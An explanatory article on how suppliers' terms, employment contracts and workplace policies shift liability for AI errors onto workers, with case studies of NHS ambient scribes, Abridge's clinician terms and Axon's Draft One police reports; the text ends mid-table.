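# How contracts and workplace rules make workers answerable for AI errors

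## How responsibility for an AI error reaches the worker

When an AI system at work produces an error, the cost and the blame can fall on different parties. Burden shifting means moving either of them to another party by contract or by rule. (Lawyers also use the phrase for the separate question of who has to prove what in court.) A company that sells AI software can shift part of the burden to its customers through its terms of service. An employer can then try to pass some of it to its staff through an employment contract, a written policy or a statement that the worker signs when using the tool. The worker is often the last person to handle the output and the one with the least say over how the system behaves.

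### The parties and the terms between them

The developer builds and trains the underlying model. The supplier sells or licenses a product that runs on it, and may be the developer itself or a smaller software firm that pays the developer for access. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, usually the employer. The operator is the worker who uses the system, checks its output or is expected to step in when it fails. An error may also harm someone else, such as a patient, a customer or a job applicant, who has usually signed no contract with the developer or the supplier.

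Suppose a product built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, puts an invented figure into a report. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of the model, require the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three agreements in which software firms bind their own customers to Anthropic's current terms and repeat the warning about accuracy. An employer that buys from such a firm therefore accepts a duty to check that originated in Anthropic's terms. The employer needs people to do the checking, so it writes a staff policy that assigns the task to the worker. None of these steps requires anyone to ask whether the worker is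 well placed to catch the error.

Responsibility for AI errors is shifted mostly through four devices, including disclaimers and liability caps. A disclaimer is a term that says a party is not responsible for a certain kind of loss. Anthropic, for example, supplies its service and outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate, complete or error-free. A liability cap limits how much a party must pay. Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees of the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits.

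An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for a loss it suffers. Anthropic defends paying customers and their personnel against outsiders' claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to that promise. The promise does not cover claims that an output was simply wrong. Customers in turn indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims about the data they put in and about prohibited uses.

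The fourth device, used mostly by employers, is sign-off, a worker's recorded statement that they checked an AI output and accept it as their own. A click on "approve" can be enough. Sign-off builds on suppliers' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its "dots" do. Dots are agents that can act and make purchases on a person's behalf. Users must also set limits for them and review their actions and communications. The same terms require people who use OpenAI's health and finance products to exercise independent professional judgement.

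The details differ between suppliers. The business agreement that OpenAI used until the end of 2025 made the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI also warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects, and the liability cap, which was tied to twelve months of spending, did not apply in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the 2026 version still ties the cap to twelve months of spending.

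When a worker uses a personal account for a work task, the supplier's contract is with the worker. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 consumer terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT). Two annotators checked each service's terms against 59 questions and settled their differences with an adjudicator. All six suppliers disclaimed any assurance of quality. They also made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the supplier's rules, and liable for those outputs, especially towards third parties. None offered guidance on how to meet that responsibility. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, but this may not help an employee much, since EU law generally defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession.

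Larger customers can bargain over who bears the risk of AI errors. The law firm Clifford Chance writes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that under many technology agreements, customers ultimately bear the risk of an AI agent's actions unless they have negotiated heavily. In *AI Deliverables and Liability*, the law firm Morgan Lewis describes an unsettled market in which broad disclaimers remain common for standard products, while sophisticated customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards, testing and real remedies. For contracts between companies, the firm recommends placing each risk with the party best able to understand, control and reduce it. Between an employer and a worker, the same principle would leave most of the risk with the employer, who chose the tool and sets the pace of work.

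### A $500,000 error

In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler pays $60,000 a year for an AI system that drafts price quotes. The system enters the price of a single item as the price of a case. A sales clerk approves the quote, the buyer accepts it, and the wholesaler has to deliver at a loss of $500,000. The AI supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, so it owes at most $60,000 and the wholesaler bears at least $440,000 of the loss.

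The wholesaler would recover the $60,000 only in the best case, and it may well recover nothing. It first has to show that the supplier broke a promise, which is hard when the supplier made so few. It then has to show that the contract doesn't exclude its type of loss, and Clifford Chance gives lost profits from a mispriced product as an example of what standard contracts exclude. Some exceptions help the wholesaler, such as the one for gross negligence in OpenAI's former agreement. Some countries also have laws that stop companies from excluding certain liabilities, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence, but these would not help with a bad quote.

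The clerk has no contract with the supplier, and the wholesaler bears its own loss unless another rule or clause shifts it to the clerk. The most direct way to shift it would be a clause in the employment contract in which the clerk promises to repay losses from AI outputs they approved, provided a court would enforce it. Without such a clause, the wholesaler could argue that the clerk breached the duty of reasonable care that employees in many legal systems owe their employers, though the law in many places restricts or bars such claims. The wholesaler would commonly need separate legal authority to deduct the money from the clerk's wages.

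A line in a staff handbook such as "you are responsible for anything the AI produces" may give the employer grounds for discipline, but it does not by itself create a debt. Likewise, a sign-off is evidence that the clerk checked the quote, or claimed to have done so, but it is not a promise to pay.

| What the law and the contracts allow | Supplier pays | Employer bears | Clerk owes |
|---|---|---|---|
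| Claim against the supplier succeeds, up to the cap | $60,000 | $440,000 | nothing |
| Disclaimer or excluded loss defeats the claim | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| Claim succeeds, and the clerk made an enforceable promise to repay up to $5,000 | $60,000 | $435,000 | $5,000 |
| Claim succeeds, and the clerk made an enforceable promise to repay without limit | $60,000 | whatever the clerk cannot pay | $440,000 |

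For a clerk earning $50,000 a year, the debt in the last row is nearly nine years' gross pay. The employer would be unlikely to collect much of it. The clerk would also have accepted the kind of unlimited liability that the supplier had refused, even though the supplier had far more money and far more control over the error.

Morgan Lewis recommends excluding the supplier's liability where a claim results from the customer's failure to perform an agreed safeguard, such as human review. If the wholesaler's contract contains that exclusion and the clerk approved the quote without reading it, the wholesaler can lose its claim to the $60,000 as well. An employer under such a contract has a reason to collect sign-offs even if the reviews catch very few errors, because the sign-offs are its proof that the reviews took place.

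### When the loss falls on an outsider

An AI error can also harm someone other than the wholesaler. If the system drafts a wrong safety instruction, the clerk sends it, and a customer is injured as a result, the customer can usually claim against the employer under vicarious liability, the rule that an employer answers to outsiders for wrongs its employees commit in their work. The customer does not have to prove that the employer itself was careless, only that an employee committed a legal wrong, typically negligence, that was closely enough connected with the job. Courts justify the rule by reasoning that the employer profits from the work, directs it, and can insure against its risks.

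Vicarious liability makes the employer liable for a worker's wrong, but in most common-law countries the worker remains personally liable too. Claimants normally pursue the employer because the employer can pay. To rely on vicarious liability for an AI error, an injured person has to prove that the worker was careless, even when only the employer's money is at stake. If the worker took every reasonable care and the error was undetectable, the employer may not be vicariously liable. The claimant then needs another basis for the claim, such as the employer's own fault in choosing the tool or a defect in the product.

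Agency law governs the relationship between a person who acts for another (the agent) and the person they act for (the principal). An agent who stays within their authority generally binds the principal to a deal without being personally bound by it, so the clerk in the example does not owe the buyer the goods. The "agents" that AI companies sell are software, not legal agents. Loyal Agents, a project that reviewed AI suppliers' terms in April 2026, found clauses in the business terms of OpenAI and xAI stating that neither company acts as its customer's agent.

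A franchise is a business run by an independent owner under another company's brand, standards and required systems. Because the owner is not an employee, the brand is usually not vicariously liable for the business's wrongs, and the owner bears the business's losses. The owner can therefore be left with all the losses caused by software that the brand's contract requires them to use.

The doctrine of unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a contract term that is grossly unfair and was not freely bargained for. Judges consider how unequal the parties were when they made the contract and how one-sided the result is. A worker who had to promise to repay AI losses without limit, or lose the job, would have an obvious argument, though its chances of success vary between legal systems.

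### Four ways in which a worker answers

A worker can be held responsible for an AI error in four ways, each with its own decision-maker and penalty. One is a claim by the person harmed. A court decides the claim, and the claimant has to prove a legal wrong. The remedy is money, which the employer or its insurer usually pays if the employee was acting in the course of the job.

A worker may also have to repay the employer or the supplier, as in the lower rows of the table. Suppliers rarely have a contract with an individual worker, unless the worker uses a personal account. Employers do, but there is little documentation of clauses that make individual staff pay for AI errors. Employment contracts are mostly private, unlike suppliers' terms, and the advice from Clifford Chance and Morgan Lewis is about how companies divide losses between themselves. Such clauses may exist in some numbers,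 but the public record does not show that they are common.

Discipline and dismissal are much better documented. The employer decides, often based only on a breach of policy, and the worker can lose pay or the job even where no court would order them to repay anything. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, treats AI as a work tool subject to the ordinary rules of discipline. Lapointe considers it fair to discipline an employee who causes a critical mistake by copying a hallucination (a confident falsehood generated by the model) into a client's document without reviewing it. Lapointe distinguishes this from the case of an employee who had the training, followed the policy, double-checked and still missed the error. Lapointe also expects the employer to have approved tools, training and review rules in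 place first, and to investigate before punishing anyone. That standard is reasonable, but it depends on what "double-checked" can mean for a given tool.

The last way responsibility reaches the worker is through professional or criminal sanctions. A licensing body can suspend a doctor or a lawyer, and a prosecutor can charge an official who signs a false statement with the knowledge or intent the offence requires. These duties fall on the person who signs. An employer can pay damages on a worker's behalf, but it cannot take on their suspension or criminal sentence.

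A single error can set off several of these at once, and a worker who is spared one can still face another. The wholesaler might absorb the whole $440,000 and still dismiss the clerk.

### What it takes to inspect an output

Almost every duty described so far is essentially a duty to check AI output, and workers can't do that from the output alone. They need the input, which for the clerk means the price list and the buyer's request. They need the system's reasons, or at least the sources and steps behind the result. They need to know how often the system fails and at what, because a clerk who knows that it confuses items with cases will check the units first. They need logs of what the system did and in what order, especially when an agent completes several steps before anyone sees a result. They also need enough time, and a clerk who handles thirty quotes an hour has only two minutes for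 each, or less with interruptions.

Employers themselves often lack some of this information and control. Clifford Chance warns that under older technology contracts the customer, here the employer, may have no right to see logs or decision traces, to learn why an agent acted as it did, or to suspend or override it in real time. If the employer has no right to obtain the logs, its workers cannot inspect them either. The employer must still justify the agent's behaviour to regulators and courts, and the EU's AI Act has its own requirements for human oversight.

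The six consumer services that Pandit and colleagues examined add two further obstacles. Suppliers combine the user's request with hidden instructions, known as system prompts, so the user does not see the whole input. The suppliers of all six also reserved the right to change the service without notice, so an error rate that a worker measured in March may no longer hold in June.

In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats people placed inside automated decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that a person might legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Information includes input, reasons, error rates and logs. Power is a separate requirement, so a clerk who can see that a quote is wrong but has no authority to stop it does not meet these conditions.

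### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which they had limited control. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In the automated system, however, the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. This can happen by accident or by intention.

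The idea grew out of aviation. In 2015 Elish and Tim Hwang traced the history of accountability in automated flight and described a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the legal and moral liability for an accident. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a well-known example of the conditions they had in mind. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, now in manual control with unreliable readings, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The crew made errors, but they had to take over from the automation when the aircraft was hardest to fly, and a verdict of "pilot error" leaves out the sensors, the cockpit design and the training.

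Crootof and colleagues distinguish a liability sponge, which merely absorbs liability, from a moral crumple zone, which does so to the benefit of someone else, such as the designers, buyers and managers who may have been better able to prevent the accident. They add that judges in the United States regularly hold the nearby human liable for accidents involving robots. In the wholesaler's case, the clerk becomes a moral crumple zone if nobody looks beyond the approval click to ask why the system confused items with cases, or who set a target of thirty quotes an hour.

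Elish built the concept from several high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them, so it explains a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates. The concept also doesn't mean that every operator is blameless. A clerk who had the price list open, ten minutes to spare and the authority to reject the quote deserves some of the blame for approving it unread.

In a survey by IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics, 43% of 8,800 full-time employees said that the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI. The survey ran from April to June, also covered 1,500 heads of human resources, and was published in September. IBM sells AI systems and consulting on how to adopt them, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help. The figure also measures what employees perceive, not how many were reprimanded, dismissed or made to repay money. Lapointe says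 of the same survey that taking the blame is not the same as suffering unfair discipline.

Of the heads of human resources surveyed, 41% believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs, and 80% believed that AI creates "invisible" work such as validating recommendations and fixing mistakes. IBM reports that 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding the AI where the head of human resources at least shared responsibility for which decisions stay with people, compared with 43% where the department only advised. This is a correlation, and companies that give human resources that responsibility may be better places to work in other ways.

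The mismatch between responsibility and control begins well above the clerk. In June, IBM (2026) reported a separate survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, in which two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

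## Medical scribes: the doctor who signs the AI's note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, after which it counts as the doctor's own record. NHS bodies often call the products ambient voice technology, or AVT. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 of these products were in use and that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses.

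Unlike the sales clerk with the price quotes, the doctor was present at the visit and can check the AI's draft against memory. Sign-off should therefore work as a safeguard here if it works anywhere.

### From the conversation to the signature

Suppose a patient mentions that two weeks ago she stopped taking ramipril, a common drug for high blood pressure, because it made her cough. Her remark could be lost at any of several steps before it reaches her record.

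The first is the recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, warns that the microphone's distance and position can affect the result. Some software also discards sound it treats as inessential, to keep files small. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* lists this "lossy compression" among the main issues experts have raised. If the words "I stopped" are lost at this stage, no later step can restore them.

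Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. It can confuse drugs whose names sound similar, or attribute the patient's words to the doctor. NHS England lists complex terminology, abbreviations, fast speech, accents and speech disorders among the causes of error.

A large language model next writes the note from the transcript, often following a template. Some products copy sentences from the transcript. Others combine information into new sentences, which gives the model more room to change the meaning. NHS England gives the example of a model recording a hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. In the patient's case, the model might write "continues ramipril", or mention the cough and leave out the drug.

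Many products also suggest clinical codes, draft a referral letter or fill in fields in the patient's record. One mistake can then appear in several places, and correcting the note may not correct the letter.

The doctor's review is the last step, and it can fail too. NHS England warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

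If the draft wrongly says "continues ramipril", reading it may remind the doctor what the patient said. But if the draft omits the drug, the doctor has to recall the remark unprompted and then notice that it is missing. A fluent, well-organised note makes that less likely, because nothing in it looks unfinished.

The omission can also mislead the next reader. If the note doesn't say that a drug was stopped, a hospital doctor will probably assume that the patient still takes it. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* says that scribes not only transcribe but also judge which information is important enough to include in a summary.

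Published measurements suggest that omissions are also the more common error. For a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for the scribe company Tortus, had clinicians annotate 450 notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts, in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the models left out 1,712 (3.45%) that the clinicians thought belonged in the note.

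That is roughly one unsupported sentence in every two or three notes and nearly four omissions per note. Most of the omissions were minor, but the clinicians classed 286 of them as major, along with 84 of the unsupported sentences, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. An unsupported sentence was therefore more likely than an omission to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions.

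These figures are a poor guide to the error rate of a product on sale in late 2026. The models are old, and the averages include results from prompts that the team later improved. The experiments also started from transcripts, so they left out errors from recording and speech recognition. The finding about omissions is more likely to hold than the exact percentages, since any summary has to leave things out.

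*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, published by Paul Lukac and colleagues in 2025, reports a randomised trial at UCLA. The researchers assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's AI scribe, use Nabla's or work as usual for two months. Physicians using Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on their notes than the control group, while those using Microsoft's showed no significant change. Users of both reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with omissions among the most common. Because the trial relied on physicians to report these errors, it could not count the ones they missed.

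Time in the note combines reading, correcting and writing from scratch, so it also doesn't measure how long the physician spent checking the draft. Less time could mean that the draft was good or that the physician barely read it.

To check a note fully, the doctor would have to read the transcript of the visit. A ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces 1,500 words, which would take about six minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. A 200-word note takes less than one minute. A doctor who has to read every transcript in full loses most of the benefit of the scribe. In practice, the doctor reads the note and relies on memory for the rest.

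### Abridge's terms for clinicians

Abridge, an American company, sells an AI scribe to hospitals and individual clinicians. Its clinician terms, last updated in November 2025, bind anyone who clicks "accept" or uses the platform. The main provisions divide the risk as follows.

| Clause | What the clinician accepts |
|---|---|
| Consent (2a, 2c) | The clinician alone is responsible for getting the patient's consent to the recording. |
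| Acceptable use (2e) | The clinician will not share inaccurate or misleading content, use the platform in a way that may harm anyone, or publish test results without Abridge's written consent. |
| Warranty (11b) | Abridge promises a professional service that substantially matches its documentation. |
| Disclaimer (11d) | Abridge otherwise supplies the service "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, complete or free of errors. |
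| Indemnity (12) | The clinician defends and reimburses Abridge when an outsider's claim arises from the clinician's breach of the terms. |
| Cap (13) | Abridge owes at most $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, and nothing for lost profits or indirect losses. |
| Disputes (15) | Disputes go to arbitration unless the clinician opts out within 30 days, and the clinician has one year to bring a claim. |

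No clause requires the clinician to check every note, but the disclaimer comes closest. It makes the clinician responsible for advice and diagnoses based on their professional judgement, their review of the data and their own evaluation of the patient. The effect is similar because Abridge doesn't promise that the note is right, so the person who relies on it has to check it.

The indemnity applies only where the clinician has broken the terms, and whether signing a wrong note breaks them is debatable. The acceptable use policy forbids sharing "inaccurate" content, which, read literally, could include a note that Abridge's own software got wrong. If a harmed patient then sued Abridge, the company could ask the doctor to pay for its defence and any damages. The liability cap would not help the doctor, because it limits only what Abridge and its licensors and suppliers owe.

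A doctor could reasonably argue that Abridge wrote the ban on inaccurate content to deal with abuse of the platform, since it appears in a list with bans on defamation, pornography and harassment. Courts also tend to read unclear wording against the party that drafted it. But a doctor who clicks "accept" takes on the risk that this argument fails, and malpractice insurance often excludes liabilities that a doctor has assumed by contract.

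Patients often bring malpractice claims more than a year after treatment. A doctor who first learns of an error from a patient's lawsuit could therefore be too late to claim against Abridge under the one-year limit, depending on when the law treats the doctor's own claim as having arisen.

The ban on publishing test results makes it harder for doctors to check the scribe's notes. If a clinic finds that the scribe tends to leave stopped medicines out of notes, it needs Abridge's consent before telling other clinics. Abridge may have fair reasons for the clause, such as preventing misleading comparisons by competitors, but it makes error rates harder for users to learn.

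The patient has not agreed to these terms. The cap is written to cover claims by third parties, but a contract between a doctor and a company does not normally take away an outsider's rights.

### What a hospital's contract can change

A hospital that buys Abridge signs its own master agreement and has more bargaining power than a single doctor. It can ask for a higher liability cap, an indemnity from the supplier, access to logs or a longer retention period for recordings. The hospital also controls the account the doctor uses for work under that agreement and can suspend it.

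A hospital's better terms do not automatically cover its doctors. Abridge applies all of its clinician terms to a clinician's account and use of the platform, "notwithstanding any master agreement". A hospital could protect its doctors by getting Abridge to agree that the master agreement replaces the terms they click through, or by promising to cover them for any claim under those terms. An employed doctor has good reason to ask whether the hospital has done either.

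The hospital's fees may at least raise the cap. The cap is based on the amount paid to Abridge "under any agreement" in the past 12 months, and the clause does not specify who must have paid it. A doctor who uses the scribe free of charge through a large hospital could argue that the hospital's payments count toward the cap, which would otherwise be $1,000.

Abridge intends these terms for users in the United States. In Ireland, the Medical Protection Society told regulators that similar clauses in AI providers' contracts were a significant issue in practice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

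### What NHS England asks of clinicians and organisations

In England, the doctor's duty to check comes mainly from professional standards and national guidance. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. The clinician must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any inaccuracy before they enter the record. Some outputs need further checks. For example, if the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may have to confirm the translation. NHS England kept the wording on accountability when it edited the clinicians' page in May.

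The guidance also suggests a closing sentence for letters, stating that a professional has reviewed the text and "takes responsibility for the content".

Once a professional has signed the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, which matters because a recording of a consultation is highly sensitive. But it also leaves the doctor's signed note in place while removing the only evidence that could show where an error came from. If the patient complains six months later that she had told the doctor about the ramipril, nobody can establish whether the software dropped the remark or she never made it. An organisation could reduce the problem by keeping a sample of recordings long enough to audit them, which the exception for monitoring appears to allow.

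NHS England gives organisations a longer list of duties in the July 2026 version of its adoption guidance. It asks them to appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and hazard log, and assess the effects on data protection. They should also train staff, audit the notes, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and confirm that the product works for patients with different accents.

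NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders from the same day, tells boards to confirm that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for care. It says boards should also secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's model.

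According to the letter, scribes should also free up clinical time and "help create capacity for additional appointments". That aim can conflict with the duty to review, because if managers fill all the saved time with more appointments, the doctor has more notes to check without any extra time to do it.

### The scribe as an unregulated product

The letter accompanied a decision by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for the clinician to review. The same applies to products that only draft letters or suggest codes from terms spoken aloud. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is one that saves its own notes without review and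 orders tests.

Whether an AI scribe is legally regulated as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, but each of the MHRA's examples of an unregulated scribe includes a clinician reviewing the output.

This changed the rules for suppliers. According to Surrey and Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs, NHS England's position in June 2025 was that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I registration as a medical device. The organisation or the individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant tool. The Royal College of Physicians argues that after the MHRA's decision, clinicians and hospital trusts will bear more of the responsibility for inaccurate notes. BMJ Group reports a similar objection from doctors and patient advocates, who say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

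A scribe's loss of Class I status matters more for reporting than for testing. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so Class I status never meant that a scribe had been independently tested. But makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of scribes that aren't medical devices must still meet the NHS's own clinical safety standard, but much of the work of noticing errors passes to the hospitals and doctors who use them.

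The evidence on safety is still thin. In September 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced that it had begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) describes the technology as one whose use is accelerating while its implications for patient safety are "not fully understood".

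### Who pays when a note harms a patient

An NHS doctor who signs a wrong note is unlikely to pay the patient's damages. NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, says they cover negligence claims over care that involves AI. Staff are covered even if they use a tool their organisation has not approved, as long as they use it for NHS patients in the course of their employment. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution expects claimants to pursue the treating organisation far more often than the developer.

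Hospital trusts can also be liable in their own right. NHS England refers to a non-delegable duty of care, which an organisation cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. If no other party is clearly liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, liability may default to the trust. The trust can try to recover the money from the supplier, but its chances of success depend largely on the contract it signed. NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to agree in advance on a clear way to recover money from suppliers and to require them to hold adequate indemnity cover.

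Doctors in private practice rely on their own insurance or indemnity, so a claim can raise their premiums or subscriptions. For NHS doctors, the more personal risks are their employer's disciplinary process and an investigation by the professional regulator.

No court in England appears to have decided whether a doctor is negligent for signing a note that contains an AI scribe's mistake. NHS Resolution describes the law on care delivered with AI as developing and not yet clarified by cases. For now, the general negligence test from the cases *Bolam* and *Bolitho* applies. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, followed guidance and training, and took account of its known limitations.

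The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has published an influential but non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. The law firm Clyde & Co, in its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool did not breach their duty. If the claim failed on that ground, the patient would have to consider a claim against the developer or supplier.

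A doctor who simply trusted an AI scribe's draft would struggle to use this defence, because national guidance tells clinicians to check every note, which makes unchecked trust hard to call reasonable. The defence is stronger for a doctor who read the note promptly and missed an omission that most careful colleagues would also have missed.

### Medical Protection's proposal

The Medical Protection Society, a member-owned organisation that indemnifies doctors and dentists, wants to change the law as it applies to AI suppliers. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) warns that doctors could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim over a system they barely control. Doctors risk an allegation of negligence if they reject a correct AI recommendation or follow a wrong one.

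The proposal concerns the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The injured person must prove the defect and the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The Act was written for physical goods. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that it applies where an AI system is built into a tangible product, but hospitals usually receive a scribe as software alone. Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products, as the EU has done in its revised product liability rules.

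Medical Protection gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a GP follows an AI system's recommendation for too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. In the other, an AI system finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by the result, misses a lung cancer. In both cases, the organisation wants the developer to share the liability with the doctor.

The organisation pays claims from doctors' subscriptions, so it has a financial interest in moving costs to suppliers. Its main point is still sound: a supplier that bears some of the cost of errors has more reason to prevent them, and only the supplier can fix the model.

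The proposal would probably help less with scribes than with the systems in the two examples. Under the Act, whether a product is defective depends on the safety that people are generally entitled to expect, taking into account the producer's marketing and warnings. A supplier could argue that it sold a drafting tool, told every user to check the draft, and never promised a complete note. A court might accept that argument for an error a doctor can readily see. The argument is weaker for words that the software removed from the recording before anyone could read them. Lawmakers would have to decide how far an instruction to check can excuse a product whose errors are hard to find by checking.

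The government has not committed to changing the law. In Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors*, a health department spokesperson welcomed the report and said the department would review its recommendations. The spokesperson also mentioned guidance from NHS Resolution, which has since come out, but it explains the existing law. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing product liability and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026. A separate national commission on healthcare AI reported in September. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices and stronger enforcement powers. Monitoring rules written for devices would do little for a plain scribe that falls outside the definition of a device.

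### The case for leaving the duty with the doctor

There are good reasons to keep the doctor responsible for the note. The doctor heard the conversation, examined the patient and knows which details matter. If something in the draft looks wrong, the doctor can ask about it before the patient leaves, which no one at the software company can do. Doctors also hold licences and have insurance or indemnity cover, and long before AI they were signing letters that secretaries had typed from dictation. If a rule released them from checking the note, no one would be responsible for reading it.

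Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, makes the supplier's version of this case in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), arguing that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Training could well help, particularly if doctors learn which kinds of detail a product tends to omit. But it costs the supplier much less than improving the product, and it leaves the doctor's workload unchanged.

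The measured errors support the argument that doctors can catch false statements in the note because they were in the room. A doctor who reads "continues ramipril" a minute after hearing that the patient has stopped it should notice the error, and it is fair to hold the doctor responsible for signing the note unread. The argument is weaker when the doctor checks the notes later. By the end of a clinic with 25 patients, the doctor may no longer remember which of them had stopped a drug, so having been in the room helps much less.

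The case for holding the doctor responsible is weakest for omissions, which were the more frequent error in Asgari's experiments. The doctor has to spot them from memory, often without time to read the transcript, which may also lack the missing words. Even a careful doctor will miss some. Treating every missed omission as carelessness would make the doctor a guarantor of the software, which goes further than ordinary negligence law.

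Healthcare organisations can do much to help doctors meet their duty to check the AI's notes. They can set aside time for review straight after each consultation and measure omissions by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. They can also encourage doctors to read the main points back to the patient before the consultation ends, since the patient also knows what was said.

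## Police reports: Draft One and the officer's signed statement

Like a doctor who signs a scribe's note, a police officer who signs an AI's draft was present for the events it describes and can check the text against memory. But a police report can lead to a criminal charge, and the officer may have to defend it in court months later against a lawyer looking for mistakes.

The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that American criminal courts rely on plea bargains for more than 95% of cases. Often nobody else tests an AI-assisted report, so the officer's own review may be the only check it gets.

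### From the body camera to the draft

The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and is the largest provider of police body cameras in the United States.

Suppose an officer answers a call about a stolen jacket. Outside the shop she tells a man, "The clerk says you took it." He says "yeah", meaning only that he has understood her.

When the officer stops recording, her camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, explains the next steps. After about five minutes, she can request a draft. She selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length between roughly 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details she might add, which she can type or dictate. A language model then turns the transcript and her notes into a narrative,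 written by default in the first person, as the officer.

The model uses the audio but not the video, so it cannot take into account that the man shook his head. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. If the audio lacks something the report needs, the software inserts a bracketed placeholder, which the officer must deal with before submitting the report. But in the example, the draft may read "He admitted taking the jacket" with no placeholder, because nothing appears to be missing.

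Some errors are easy to spot. *draft one*, a series of posts by Cushing, Maass and Masnick on the technology site Techdirt, mentions a report from Utah in which the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. The false admission is much harder to catch, especially for an officer who already believes that the man took the jacket.

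She can read the transcript beside the draft, but it contains the same bare "yeah", so she needs the recording to judge what he meant. Her department decides whether she can play it. New user roles in Axon's system don't include permission to view video or hear audio unless an administrator grants it, but people in a role without that permission can still read transcripts and use Draft One.

### What a department can switch on or off

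Departments choose most of the safeguards. The main ones in the May 2026 guide are these:

| Setting | As supplied | What it does |
|---|---|---|
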